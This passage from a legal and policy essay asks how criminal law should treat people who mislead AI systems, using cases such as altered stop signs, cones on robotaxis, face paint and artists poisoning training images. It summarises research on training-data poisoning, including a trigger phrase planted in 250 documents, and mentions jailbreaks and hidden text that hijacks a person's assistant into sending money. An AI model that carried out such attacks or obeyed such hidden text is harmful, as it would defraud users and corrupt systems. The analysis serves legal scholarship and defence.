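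The infraction requirement may prove awkward. Under the Act, the test is whether a human in control of the car would have broken the law by doing the same thing, assuming that nobody could prove what that person was thinking. This test works when the saboteur puts a sticker on a stop sign, because a human who drives past a legible stop sign commits an offence. If the saboteur steals the sign, though, a human driver would not break the law merely by failing to stop. The prosecution would have to find another infraction, such as careless driving, although stealing the sign is at least as dangerous as altering it.

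The new offence also applies only when the vehicle that makes the mistake is an *authorised* automated vehicle. In May 2026 ministers brought into force rules that let operators get permits for automated passenger services. If a car running under such a permit was not also authorised, section 22B would not apply to a saboteur who made it hit someone. The section also does not apply when an altered sign misleads a human driver. The Commissions saw merit in covering conventional vehicles too, and the distinction seems hard to justify when the victim's family suffers the same loss in either case.

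Scotland has no equivalent of either section, but it has a general offence of culpable and reckless conduct. A court used it to convict a farmer who had let smoke from a burning field drift across a road, where it led to a collision. A prosecutor could presumably use the same offence against someone whose smoke blinded only a car's cameras.

| Offence | What the accused must do | Effect or danger required | Fault element |
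|---|---|---|---|
| US laser pointer offence | Aim a laser pointer at an aircraft or its flight path | None | Knowledge |
| US aircraft sabotage law | Interfere with someone operating an aircraft | Interference, but no injury | Intent to endanger, or reckless disregard for life |
| US ban on radio interference | Interfere with licensed or government radio signals | Interference, but no danger | Wilfulness or malice |
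| Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018 | Shine a laser towards a vehicle | Actual or likely dazzling or distraction of a person with control | None stated, but there is a defence for careful people who did not mean to do it |
| Road Traffic Act, section 25 | Tamper with a vehicle's mechanism | None | None stated |
| Road Traffic Act, section 22A | Interfere with a vehicle, road or traffic equipment | Danger obvious to a reasonable person | Intention to interfere |
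| Road Traffic Act, section 22B (not yet in force) | Break section 22A | A traffic infraction by an authorised automated vehicle that causes death or serious injury | Intention to interfere |

### Cones on robotaxis

In July 2023 activists from an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel stopped driverless taxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. California's Public Utilities Commission was due to vote on 13 July on whether Waymo and Cruise could run paid services across the whole city. The group complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles and put the public under surveillance. In a video quoted by Fortune (2023), it told viewers to place the cone gently and to "make sure the car is empty".

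KQED described two masked people running into a busy street on a hill and putting a cone on a car, which flashed its orange lights and did not move. On another night, according to Mission Local, the group left a Waymo and a Cruise stranded in the middle of Steiner Street. The companies' staff could arrive in as little as ten minutes, but KION reported that a car could not move until a technician reset it.

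It is debatable whether the activists misled an AI system. The cone was real, and a car with an unexpected object on its bonnet may be right to stop. The activists exploited a cautious response, much as the two Norwegian investors exploited a broker's algorithm with genuine trades. But they also chose the cone to make the car stop when it had no other reason to. A statute about false signals or adversarial patterns would probably not cover the cone, although the cone worked more reliably than most of the stickers Wang and colleagues tested.

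Waymo told The Drive that the traffic-cone protest was vandalism and that it would notify the police (*Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*). That label is legally doubtful, because vandalism in California means defacing, damaging or destroying property, and a cone lifts off without leaving a mark. California's ban on wilfully tampering with a vehicle without its owner's consent fits better. The group would speak to NPR, the American public radio network, only anonymously because it was unclear whether the cones were legal, according to a report on KQED's website.

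The activists intentionally interfered with a vehicle, so under English law section 22A would apply if the danger was obvious, which would depend on the street. A stopped car with flashing lights probably isn't obviously dangerous on a quiet, well-lit road, but it may be just over the brow of a hill. Choosing empty cars protects passengers but not a cyclist who has to swerve round one. If she were killed, section 22B would probably not help the prosecution, because a human driver who stopped after somebody put a cone on his bonnet would not normally be breaking the law. A charge of obstructing the highway would not require proof of danger.

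The most serious risk was that a stopped car would delay an ambulance or a fire engine. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an emergency vehicle uses a particular street once every four hours on average. A car that blocks the street for ten minutes then has roughly a 4% chance of being in the way. If activists do this 20 times on similar streets, the chance that at least one emergency vehicle meets a blocked street is about 57%. A driver can often get past one stationary car, but the example shows how each activist could honestly think her own cone was almost harmless while the campaign as a whole was likely to cause the kind of obstruction it was protesting against.

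The group had serious grounds for its complaints. It had catalogued hundreds of near misses and blunders by the two companies' cars. That October, officials suspended Cruise's licence after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. In England, an activist might argue that such incidents gave her "reasonable cause". The Law Commissions say the phrase protects people without formal authority "whose actions should not be criminalised", but the court must decide who meets that description.

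In February 2024, a San Francisco crowd destroyed a Waymo car (Fortune, 2024). That case raised none of the difficulties above, because destroying somebody else's car is a crime whatever its sensors detect.

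## Can intent separate resistance from sabotage?

The activists who put traffic cones on robotaxis and the saboteur who puts a sticker on a stop sign both want a car to do something its operator doesn't want. Most people would probably say the saboteur is worse because he is trying to hurt somebody. Criminal courts have long experience of sorting defendants by state of mind, so intent might separate resistance from sabotage better than technique or harm does. But people use the word "intent" for several different things, and only some of them help make that distinction.

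### Wanting, knowing, risking and failing to notice

The Model Penal Code recognises four degrees of fault, and English law uses similar ones. The table applies them to four people who alter the same road sign. The result in question is an injury to a road user.

| Degree of fault | Meaning | The person who alters the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | He acts in order to bring the result about | He wants a car to hit somebody |
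| Knowledge | He is practically certain that the result will follow, whether or not he wants it | He wants to embarrass a manufacturer and is sure that somebody will get hurt |
| Recklessness | He is aware of an unjustified risk and takes it | He wants a funny video and realises that somebody might get hurt |
| Negligence | He fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would notice | He never thinks about other traffic |

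English law sometimes treats being sure that a result will happen as equivalent to aiming at it. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a man had killed his baby son by throwing him in a rage. The House of Lords held that a jury may find that a defendant intended a serious injury he didn't want if the injury was virtually certain and he realised this. Awareness of a substantial risk was not enough, and the Lords replaced Woollin's murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

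A person intends a result, in the ordinary sense, if his plan needs it, even if he regrets it. If the founder of a driverless car company wants a rival's car to crash so that customers will lose confidence in it, he intends the crash. A side effect is a result the plan doesn't need. The demonstrator in face paint may be certain that an officer will waste a few minutes on a face the system couldn't match, but her plan would work just as well if no officer did.

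A person can also make an error almost certain without realising it. Suppose a man thinks that each driverless car has one chance in a thousand of misreading a sign he has altered, and 5,000 cars pass before the council cleans it. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one car misreads the sign is about 99%. He might honestly tell a court that he thought an error unlikely, because he was picturing a single car. Few people do this calculation, so the court would have to decide whether he realised that at least one error was almost certain.

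Recklessness in English law also depends on what the defendant realised. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop, expecting the fire to go out by itself. The fire caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because the trial judge had let the jury convict them without finding that they were aware of the risk. This rule protects people who don't understand machine learning well enough to see the risk of what they do, including some who should have asked about it.

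### Where each test goes wrong

The demonstrator, the saboteur, the teenager who tricks a car to film it and the engineer who tests her employer's cars all intend a machine to make a mistake. A law that requires an intent to mislead therefore excludes only people who mislead a machine by accident, such as a woman whose striped jumper happens to defeat a face detector. Intent separates honest from dishonest people better in the ban on market spoofing, because an honest trader wants somebody to accept his orders, while plenty of honest people want a camera to fail.

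Further intent is a better test, because an offence that requires an intention to injure spares the demonstrator but covers the saboteur even before any crash. However, it also spares the teenager, who only wants a video. Extending the offence to cover an intention to cause financial loss would still leave him out, and it would also catch a protester who hopes that a surveillance company will lose customers.

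A law that specifies the wrong purpose can miss harmful conduct and cover harmless conduct. American copyright law, for example, makes getting round a digital lock a crime only when the offender seeks commercial or financial gain. Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, report that prosecutors have generally pursued people who sell tools for this. Someone who gives the same tool away out of spite isn't seeking gain, but a security consultant paid to test the lock arguably is.

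A test based on foreseen risk to others covers the teenager if he realised that someone might get hurt, but it doesn't cover people who never thought about the risk. In England, a cone activist may be reckless if she considered ambulances and went ahead anyway, but not if she never thought about them. Lowering the requirement to negligence would cover her in both cases. But if the offence also no longer required intent to mislead, it could cover a muralist who paints a realistic road on a wall and has never heard of driverless cars.

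Recklessness also requires the risk to be *unjustified*, so a court must ask what the defendant was trying to achieve. A demonstrator's face paint may cause facial recognition software to mistake her for a stranger, whom the police then stop. Whether she was unjustified in risking that stop depends partly on the value of protesting anonymously, so two juries could agree about everything she foresaw and still disagree about her guilt.

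The defence of lawful excuse deals with justification more openly. Under England's Criminal Damage Act 1971, a person has a lawful excuse if he honestly believes, even unreasonably, that the owner would have consented to the damage if they had known of it and its circumstances. On its face, this could excuse a man who defaces a stop sign because he sincerely believes the council would have consented if it had understood how dangerous driverless cars are.

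The Court of Appeal ruled out most of that argument in March 2024, in *Attorney General's Reference (No 1 of 2023)*, a case about damage by a climate protester. It held that the circumstances of the damage do not include the merits, urgency or importance of the protester's cause. That was sensible, since otherwise the strength of somebody's convictions could decide whether he had committed a crime. But a defence based on the owner's consent does not help someone whose purpose is to expose the owner. A bank that suspects its lending model discriminates against women is unlikely to consent to an outsider manipulating the model to find out how it works.

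### Who gets to resist a machine?

That outsider resembles a case in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* by Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020). They note that a face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, and they object to computer scientists calling both "attackers". When the American defence research agency DARPA announced a programme to make machine learning "incapable of being deceived", they asked who would be doing the deceiving.

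Some attacks on AI systems could serve a good purpose. A woman could test whether a face recognition system was trained on her photograph, which might tell her whether she can sue the company. A photographer could alter pictures of a protest before publishing them, so that software cannot identify the people in them. Extracting the workings of a lender's model may be one of the few ways to find out whether it uses race or gender. A law that banned these techniques would protect AI operators from scrutiny as well as from crime.

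Albert and colleagues also note that people often have no say in whether such a system is used on them. At the time, anyone who wanted to opt out of Clearview AI, which built its face search from internet photos, had to send the company a picture of their government ID. This is a strong reason to doubt that the operator's wishes should determine what counts as wrongdoing. The argument is weaker for stickers on stop signs, because a cyclist at the junction never agreed to the sticker either.

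Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum make a similar case in *Obfuscation* (2015). They define obfuscation as deliberately adding ambiguous, confusing or misleading information to interfere with surveillance and data collection. Nissenbaum helped develop TrackMeNot, a browser extension that hides a user's real searches among automatic decoys. The book's argument starts from an imbalance of power. A search company knows a great deal about its users, but they know little about what it does with the information, and refusing to use such services can put them at a disadvantage. Someone who cannot refuse may still be able to make the data collected about them less useful.

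Brunton and Nissenbaum take seriously the complaints that obfuscation is dishonest, wastes resources, pollutes data and lets some people free-ride on others who remain visible. Decoy searches, for example, use electricity and may spoil statistics that help researchers. The two authors think whether obfuscation is justified depends on the user's ends and on whether less harmful means were available. That is good ethical advice, but a criminal court would struggle to apply it, because the court would have to assess a company's data practices before deciding whether a user had done wrong.

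Political philosophers have mostly discussed resistance that breaks the law. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defined civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious act against the law, usually aimed at changing a law or policy. Such protesters accept the legal consequences, which shows they respect the legal system while opposing part of it. Rawls also thought they should normally try legal means first and should protest only against clear and serious injustices. He was writing about nearly just societies, so his conditions would be a poor guide for a dissident in a dictatorship.

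Someone who hides from a camera to escape a penalty does not fit this definition. Rawls had another term, conscientious evasion, for secretly disobeying a law on grounds of conscience, such as a law that required people to return escaped slaves. His example shows why secrecy alone cannot make resistance illegitimate. If no law forbids the demonstrator's make-up, she is not disobeying at all, so she does not need a theory of disobedience to justify wearing it.

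Candice Delmas goes further in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), arguing that disobedience can be justified even when it is secret, evasive, offensive or, in some cases, violent. She thinks the reasons people usually give for obeying the law, such as fairness and a duty to support justice, can require them to resist when institutions are seriously unjust. Resisters must still respect other people's interests. On her account, a group that secretly disrupts an oppressive face recognition system might be justified, but one that makes cars miss stop signs would have to explain why strangers should bear the danger.

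### Objections to private judgement

All these writers let people judge whether a system deserves their cooperation. But sincere people can be badly wrong. A man who believes that driverless cars are part of a plot may be as conscientious as someone who opposes an unlawful police database. If he also acts in public, physically harms no one and accepts his punishment, he looks more civil than the demonstrator in make-up.

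Rawls replied that people cannot escape making this judgement, but are responsible for how they act on it. The ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, is similar. Members may break a rule if they have a compelling ethical justification, but they must consider the consequences and accept responsibility. This is a reasonable standard for an individual, but that doesn't mean the law should acquit everyone who meets it. A court can recognise that a defendant acted on conscience by reducing the sentence, without ruling that the cause was right.

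Resistance can also harm people who never joined it. Albert and colleagues describe an imagined contest in which protesters wear masks, a government trains its system to recognise partly covered faces, and the protesters turn to patterned clothes and printed glasses. The government then identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. Albert and colleagues use the story to warn engineers against strengthening surveillance, but the warning applies equally to protesters, since everybody who walks down the street would have to live with the new cameras. However, a government might buy those cameras whatever the protesters do.

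Techniques also spread. Burglars can use a pattern published for protesters, and publishing it may be legal. Park and Albert explain that American free-speech law protects publishing code in many circumstances, but that the risk of prosecution grows the more specifically someone intends a tool for crime. The author's intent usually matters more than how people use the tool. How much the spread matters depends on what malicious users could already do. Face paint adds little for a burglar who owns a balaclava, but a simple program for corrupting training data could give a propagandist a new capability.

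### Spoiling the training data

Artists have used Nightshade, a free program released by a group at the University of Chicago in January 2024, to disrupt the training of image generators. Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues had described the program in *Nightshade* (2023). Image generators learn from captioned pictures. Nightshade slightly alters a picture of a dog, for example, so that software learning from it registers features of a cat while people still see a dog. If a developer trains on enough of these pictures, the generator starts to produce cats when users ask for dogs.

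In the group's experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. So few are enough because even an enormous training set can contain relatively few examples of any one thing. As an invented example, suppose a set has a billion pictures and only 2,000 have a particular word in their captions. Adding 100 altered pictures captioned with that word changes the whole set by one part in ten million, but they make up almost 5% of the examples for that word.

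The damage also spread to related words, and attacks on many prompts at once could make the generator's output worse overall. The researchers ran these experiments on models they had trained themselves, so the results do not show that artists have harmed a commercial product. Developers can also defend against Nightshade. In 2025 Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, a system that detected Nightshade's alterations with 99.98% accuracy in their tests and could remove them.

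Text may be easier to poison than people had assumed. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that planting 250 documents in the training data made language models produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The number needed was about the same for the smallest model they tested and for one about 20 times larger, which had learned from far more text. A small group could write that many documents. But the effect is narrow, and making a model worse at everything might be much harder.

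A campaign called Poison Fountain set out to do something like that in January 2026. According to *The Register*, its anonymous organisers said some of them worked for American AI companies. They asked website owners to feed material that included subtly faulty computer code to the companies' crawlers, the programs that collect training data. The organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and said openly that they wanted to damage it. We can't tell from the Anthropic experiment, which partly inspired them, whether faulty code on this scale would work.

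Propagandists also have reason to use the same method. A pro-Russian network called Pravda published millions of articles in 2024, apparently meant more for software than for human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of its tests. Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate, about 5%, later that year. They thought chatbots mostly cited the network when better sources on a topic were scarce. Both studies tested chatbots that could search the web, so neither shows how much of the propaganda entered the models through training.

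Intent separates these three groups less well than one might expect. Nightshade's makers say they want companies to pay artists for licences, and that their goal is to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive, not to break models. That motive is much more attractive than a propagandist's. But the poisoned pictures raise the cost of training only by spoiling the model or forcing the company to filter them out. An artist who counts on spoiling the model intends that damage in law, as Poison Fountain's organisers do, because it is a means to her end.

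The groups differ more clearly in whom they harm if they succeed. When Nightshade works, someone who asks an image generator for a dog gets a cat. Faulty code could end up in software that a hospital uses, and false news can mislead a voter. Sites can also deter crawlers without affecting the public. In March 2025 the internet company Cloudflare began leading unwelcome crawlers into a maze of machine-written pages. It filled the pages with accurate scientific facts unrelated to the site, because it did not want to add to the misinformation online.

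A prosecutor could make a reasonable case against the artist under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. She knowingly uploads information, intending to impair a model without its owner's permission. Poisoning also fits the Act's definition of damage better than evasion does. Calling the altered picture self-defence would not necessarily protect her from liability, because courts have long held people liable for setting traps on their own property, as in *Katko v. Briney* (1971), where a shotgun rigged in an empty Iowa farmhouse wounded a thief.

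The defence would answer that a shotgun injures a person, whereas a spoiled picture is merely less useful to someone who took it without asking. She changed her own work and put it on her own website. The company's crawler then copied it, and its engineers chose to train on it. On that view, she only transmitted a picture to the public, and the company's own actions caused any harm that followed. Whether the company was entitled to copy the picture is a separate dispute, but even a lawful copier has no general right to have other people's pictures suit its purposes.

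In England, the wording of the Computer Misuse Act is less favourable to her. She can commit the offence of impairing a computer without having a particular computer in mind, and causing an act counts as doing it. Her best argument is that she did nothing to the company's computer and only left something that the company chose to use. The defence seems to have the stronger argument in both countries, though no court appears to have settled the question.

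Her position would be quite different if she sold the same picture to a library that licenses images for training and assured the library that the picture was suitable. She would then be taking money for goods she had secretly spoiled, which looks like ordinary fraud. The difference between the two cases is her promise to the buyer, since her dislike of AI, her program and the effect on the model could be the same in both.

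### Good motives and the same technique

Security researchers deceive systems to make them safer, and their methods can be indistinguishable from a criminal's. An engineer may put a pattern in front of a camera to see whether it fails, as a saboteur would when practising. Park and Albert say that research on one's own devices generally doesn't violate the federal hacking law, and that anyone testing someone else's should get written permission. This advice works for a car or a security camera, but a researcher studying a commercial chatbot can reach it only through the company's computers, usually on the company's terms.

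In 2022 the US Justice Department told its lawyers not to prosecute good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy covers testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw if the researcher works in a way designed to avoid harm and uses the results primarily to improve security or safety. It does not protect someone who finds a flaw and then extorts money from the owner while calling himself a researcher. These conditions cover a person's conduct before and after the test as well as his motive, which makes them easier to check than motive alone.

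The protection is still limited. Park and Albert point out that the policy does not bind courts, and it leaves companies free to sue. *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), a briefing by the digital rights group EFF, notes that the policy covers only people engaged "solely" in good-faith research. If prosecutors read that word strictly, the policy might not protect a doctoral student who also hoped for a job offer. It might also not protect someone testing a model for racial bias, since bias is not obviously a security flaw.

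Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed another kind of protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. They also asked for a technical safe harbour, a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for this work, since a company can end a study of its model by closing an account, without going to court.

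Under the proposal, independent bodies could help decide which researchers get access, to stop companies from choosing only friendly ones. This is its most useful feature, since a company has an interest in calling an embarrassing test malicious. But the promise would bind only the company that made it, so a prosecutor could still bring charges. It also should not prevent a woman from suing if a careless researcher used her face to test whether a model would make sexual images.

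### Britain's search for a defence

British law has no specific defence for a researcher who gains access without permission, and Parliament has considered several ways to write one. In Parallel Parliament's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill Debate* (2022), Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer, introduced an amendment with a defence that could apply if the owner would have consented to the test had they known the reasons for it. The amendment listed other grounds, including that the test was necessary for detecting crime. The consent ground would protect a researcher whose unexpected test the company would have welcomed, but the outsider investigating the bank would need one of the others.

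A wider version, which came before the House of Lords in March 2026, would have protected acts that were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or justified in the public interest. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Coffey accepted the first ground but not the second, which she thought people used to justify too many things. Lord Fuller called the amendment a "hackers' charter" and said the public interest was in the eye of the beholder. He also complained that hackers would be guilty only if they found nothing.

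That last complaint is about luck, and a careful drafter could address it by requiring that the test be judged on what the researcher knew when she began. His worry about the public interest is harder to answer, because protesters, researchers and propagandists can all claim to serve it, and a researcher would not learn whether a jury agreed until after she had taken the risk.

Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, proposed a narrower definition of ethical research in February 2026, as part of a proposed review of the law. Under *New Clause 18* (TheyWorkForYou, 2026), the research would have to aim to make an essential service or its suppliers more resilient. The researcher would also have to keep the findings secure and share them only with people responsible for the system's security. This would make good faith easier to prove, but it would rule out telling the public about a flaw that the owner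 refused to fix. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government was working on a "limited defence" to the offence of unauthorised access.

The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* (May 2026) cites people briefed on the plan, who said the defence would cover only the scanning of internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, before confirming that it was real. They would also need to be British and to hold an accreditation that only about 300 people had, roughly 0.4% of the industry's workforce. Jen Ellis, a government adviser, said that tying the defence to professional status would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

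Her criticism is fair, although accreditation does solve a problem, because the police can check a certificate in minutes but cannot check a motive. Still, a certificate shows who someone is and gives little evidence of why he ran a particular test. A consultant can steal data despite being accredited, and a student can find a dangerous flaw and report it at once without any accreditation.

The CyberUp Campaign, which wants the Computer Misuse Act changed, reported in *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* (July 2026) that the government still expected to include reform in a forthcoming National Security Bill. If the defence keeps the limits reported in May, it will do little for people who study how to mislead AI systems, because they do not usually scan networks and the charge they have most reason to fear is the separate offence of impairing a computer. The minister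 had spoken only of a defence to unauthorised access.

### Can anyone prove good faith?

A claim to have been doing research is weak evidence by itself, because thieves can make it too. If the police catch 60 researchers and 40 thieves probing companies' systems, all the researchers and 36 of the thieves might say that they were doing research. Of those 96 people, about 63% would be telling the truth, hardly more than the 60% of the whole group who are researchers.

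Now suppose that 48 of the researchers, but only two of the thieves, had reported the flaw to its owner before anyone caught them. Of the 50 who reported it, 96% are researchers. Reporting is better evidence than a claim because the owner may fix the flaw before a thief who reports it can use it. But 12 honest researchers had not yet reported anything, and a law that accepted only a report as proof would convict them along with the thieves.

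The figures are invented, but they suggest what kinds of evidence a court should look for. A plan written before the test is more convincing than an explanation given after an arrest. So is evidence that the researcher stopped once she had shown the flaw and used an account she had created herself, with nobody else's data in it. Park and Albert advise people whose tools turn out to have criminal users to keep any records of what they intended and how they developed the tool. Similarly, Michael Coscia's programmer could tell the jury what Coscia's trading software was for.

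Relying on such records favours people with lawyers and an institution behind them. A student who experiments out of curiosity may have no written plan, while a careful criminal may have a convincing one. This is a reason to require the prosecution to disprove good faith once a defendant has produced some evidence of it, as English law already does with some other defences. A demonstrator can rarely produce even that initial evidence, because the best way to show that she had good reason to be anonymous is to reveal who she is and whom she fears.

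AI systems that do the testing themselves complicate the question. The Record found that the British proposals did not address such systems, although the proposals would require researchers to carry out their tests personally. A court would have to decide whether the person who started the software acted in good faith. That might be easier than it sounds, because she had to give the software written instructions, and it may have logged every step.

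## How do the candidate rules handle the same cases?

A defendant's intent or foresight affects the verdict only if the offence makes it relevant. The four model rules below differ in what a prosecutor must prove, but all require deliberate deception.

The technique-based rule reads, "A person must not mislead a machine learning system with a pattern worn on the body or fixed to a road sign, text hidden from human readers, a picture altered to spoil training, or a request worded to get past a refusal."

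Under the *harm-based rule*, "a person must not mislead an automated system and so cause someone else death, injury or financial loss, if they intend that harm or are reckless about it."

Under the *endangerment rule*, "a person must not mislead an automated system if its response creates a substantial and unjustified risk of death or serious injury to someone else, and they know of that risk or are reckless about it."

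Under the graded rule, "a person must not mislead an automated system without reasonable excuse." The maximum penalty is a fine for the act alone, five years in prison if the person knowingly or recklessly creates a substantial risk of death or serious injury, and 14 years if death or serious injury follows from that risk.

### Two existing laws behind the endangerment rule

The endangerment rule borrows from section 3ZA of Britain's Computer Misuse Act and section 211.2 of the American Model Penal Code. Parliament added section 3ZA in 2015. According to the official notes to the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, the government thought the ten-year maximum for impairing a computer was too short when an attack seriously damaged something like critical national infrastructure.

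| | Section 3ZA | Section 211.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | An unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Any conduct |
| Danger or result | The act causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, a country's economy or national security | The conduct "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury |
| Fault element | Knowing that the act is unauthorised, and intending serious damage or being reckless about it | Recklessness |
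| Maximum penalty | 14 years, or life if the act causes or risks death, illness, injury or damage to national security, and the damage is serious | That of a misdemeanour, the class of crime below a felony |

Under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, damage to human welfare includes death, injury, and disruption of transport, communications, health services, or supplies of money, food, water or energy.

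Prosecutors have rarely used section 3ZA. The Crown Prosecution Service believes that Owen Flowers and Thalha Jubair, who broke into Transport for London's computers in 2024, are the first hackers successfully prosecuted under it. The network kept running safely, but the attack disrupted services, including bookings for vulnerable passengers, and repairs cost about £25 million. In *R v Flowers and Jubair* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026), the judge described the two men as reckless about the disruption and identified the relevant danger as disruption of transport. Each received a sentence of five and a half years.

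American states have adapted section 211.2 in different ways. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* keeps the words "places or may place". A North Dakota court held in *State v. Meier* that creating the potential for harm is enough, even if nobody was in danger. By contrast, the New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the second degree* requires conduct that "creates a substantial risk" of serious physical injury. If someone puts up a sticker that could not have fooled any car on the road, a prosecutor would have a better chance in North Dakota than in New York.

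The endangerment rule follows New York on this point, for a reason Robinson (2003) gives in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*. He complains that the Model Penal Code specifies when courts should blame someone for disregarding a risk but never specifies which risks citizens must not create. He would require proof that the accused actually created a prohibited risk, and leave failed attempts to the law of attempts. A court should judge whether a sticker created such a risk as of the moment the saboteur put it up, counting every car likely to pass.

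### Nine cases under four rules

The answers in the table depend on these assumptions. The protester is peaceful, and her make-up does not lead the police to stop a stranger. The researcher shows the dangerous answer only to the model's developer. The user who wants malware plans to steal money with it but has not yet run it. The hidden text makes a woman's AI assistant send £2,000 to the stranger who wrote it. The man who alters the stop sign knows from tests that his sticker fools some of the cars on the road. The cone stops an empty robotaxi on a quiet street and costs the company a few fares. The artist hopes to spoil AI models, and a developer has to pay to filter out her pictures.

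| Case | Technique-based rule | Harm-based rule | Endangerment rule | Graded rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protester in anti-recognition make-up | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Fine, unless she has a reasonable excuse |
| Shoplifter in the same make-up | Guilty | Unclear | Not guilty | Fine |
| Researcher who jailbreaks and reports | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably excused |
| User who jailbreaks to get malware | Guilty | Not guilty yet | Probably not guilty | Fine |
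| Hidden text that hijacks another person's assistant | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty | Fine |
| Altered stop sign, no crash | Guilty | Not guilty | Guilty | Up to five years |
| Altered stop sign, crash with serious injury | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Up to 14 years |
| Cone on a robotaxi | Not guilty | Guilty, if the cone misled the car | Not guilty | Fine, if the cone misled the car |
| Artist who poisons scraped images | Guilty | Probably guilty | Not guilty | Fine, unless she has a reasonable excuse |

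Calling any of these results wrong is a judgement, made here from the standpoint of a reader who has no stake in the dispute, values anonymous protest and wants to cross the road safely. Others would judge differently. A police chief might be glad to see the protester convicted, a robotaxi company would take the cone more seriously, and an illustrator and an AI developer would disagree about the artist. Nobody seems to have surveyed the public on these nine cases, but Robinson cites studies which found that people think someone who causes harm deserves more punishment than someone who tries and fails.

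Most readers would object to the technique-based rule because it makes the protester and the researcher guilty solely for using a listed method. The activist with the cone goes free only because the drafter did not think to list cones. A legislature could add them, but the next activist might use another unlisted object, such as a blanket.

The harm-based rule produces the strangest results. The man whose altered sign could have killed someone is not guilty, while the activist may be guilty because a company lost some fares. Removing financial loss from the rule would clear the activist and the artist, but also the stranger who took £2,000 from the woman's account. The shoplifter's case is unclear because the shop might have lost the goods even if its cameras had recognised her.

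Only the graded rule distinguishes properly between the two stop sign cases. Its weakness is the lowest grade, which treats the protester and the thief with the hidden text alike. The lowest grade in the Computer Misuse Act is unauthorised access, which carries up to two years in prison. Punishing access alone works for hacking because entering someone else's computer without permission is normally wrong in itself, whereas misleading a camera may not be. Without its lowest grade, the graded rule would be the endangerment rule with a heavier penalty for injury.

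The endangerment rule acquits the shoplifter, the thief with the hidden text and the user who wants malware, though most readers would want a court to convict all three. But other laws would also be in force. The shoplifter is guilty of theft. The Computer Misuse Act sets a prison term of up to five years for unauthorised access with intent to commit a serious offence such as theft, which should cover the hidden text. It also sets a term of up to two years for obtaining a program with intent to use it for hacking, whether or not a jailbroken model wrote the program. In a country without such offences, the endangerment rule would leave this conduct unpunished.

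A rule that covers too much is harder to correct than one that covers too little. If the technique-based rule makes the protester a criminal, no other statute can undo that. A new offence should therefore err on the side of being too narrow, and the endangerment rule does best by that standard.

The endangerment rule still has the defect of treating the two stop sign cases alike. Prosecutors can usually deal with this by adding a charge for the death or injury. Robinson points out that the Model Penal Code works this way: recklessly endangering someone is a misdemeanour, but if the person dies, the same conduct is manslaughter, a serious felony. If the legislature instead puts a higher maximum sentence in the endangerment rule itself, judges must avoid counting the injury twice. The judge in *Flowers and Jubair* gave a similar warning, because serious damage, or the risk of it, was already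 part of the section 3ZA offence.

### Testing the endangerment rule

"Substantial and unjustified risk" is vague, and a court's answer may depend on whether it considers the risk from each car or from all of them together. Suppose 200 driverless cars will pass the altered sign before the council cleans it. Each has a 1% chance of missing the sign, and one missed sign in 50 leads to a serious injury. The risk from any one car is then one in 5,000, which sounds slight, but the risk of at least one serious injury is 1 − 0.9998²⁰⁰, or about 4%. The court should use the larger figure because the man made a single decision that exposed everyone at the junction to all 200 cars.

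Whether a 4% risk is substantial depends on what is at stake. According to Robinson, the law prohibits a risk at a lower probability when the harm is more serious, and a useful activity justifies more risk than a useless one. He thinks the dangers of dynamiting may be justified to build a hospital but not to entertain an explosives club. A sticker that might kill a cyclist and benefits nobody should count as a substantial risk at 4%, and probably well below that.

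Some legislatures define the harm with numbers. A jury instruction from the New Jersey Courts defines "widespread injury or damage" as serious injury to at least five people, damage to at least five homes, or damage to a building that would normally have held at least 25 people. These thresholds set how severe the harm must be, but not how likely. They also create arbitrary boundaries, since serious injury to five passengers in a minibus would meet the definition but serious injury to four would not.

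Prosecutors can lead a jury to overestimate a risk by describing disasters that never happened, just as a bad outcome can. In *Flowers and Jubair*, they suggested that shutting down London's transport network could have cost up to £56 billion. The judge called this "a highly speculative exercise", because those consequences had neither happened nor been intended. The National Crime Agency still repeated the figure when it announced the sentences. A court applying the endangerment rule should ask for test results or accident data, and acquit if the prosecution offers only a frightening scenario.

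#### What the accused foresaw

Recklessness is easier to prove if the accused talked about the risk. Prosecutors in the London case had messages in which the hackers joked about the possible consequences of their attacks. A teenager who puts up a sticker and tells nobody may leave no such evidence.

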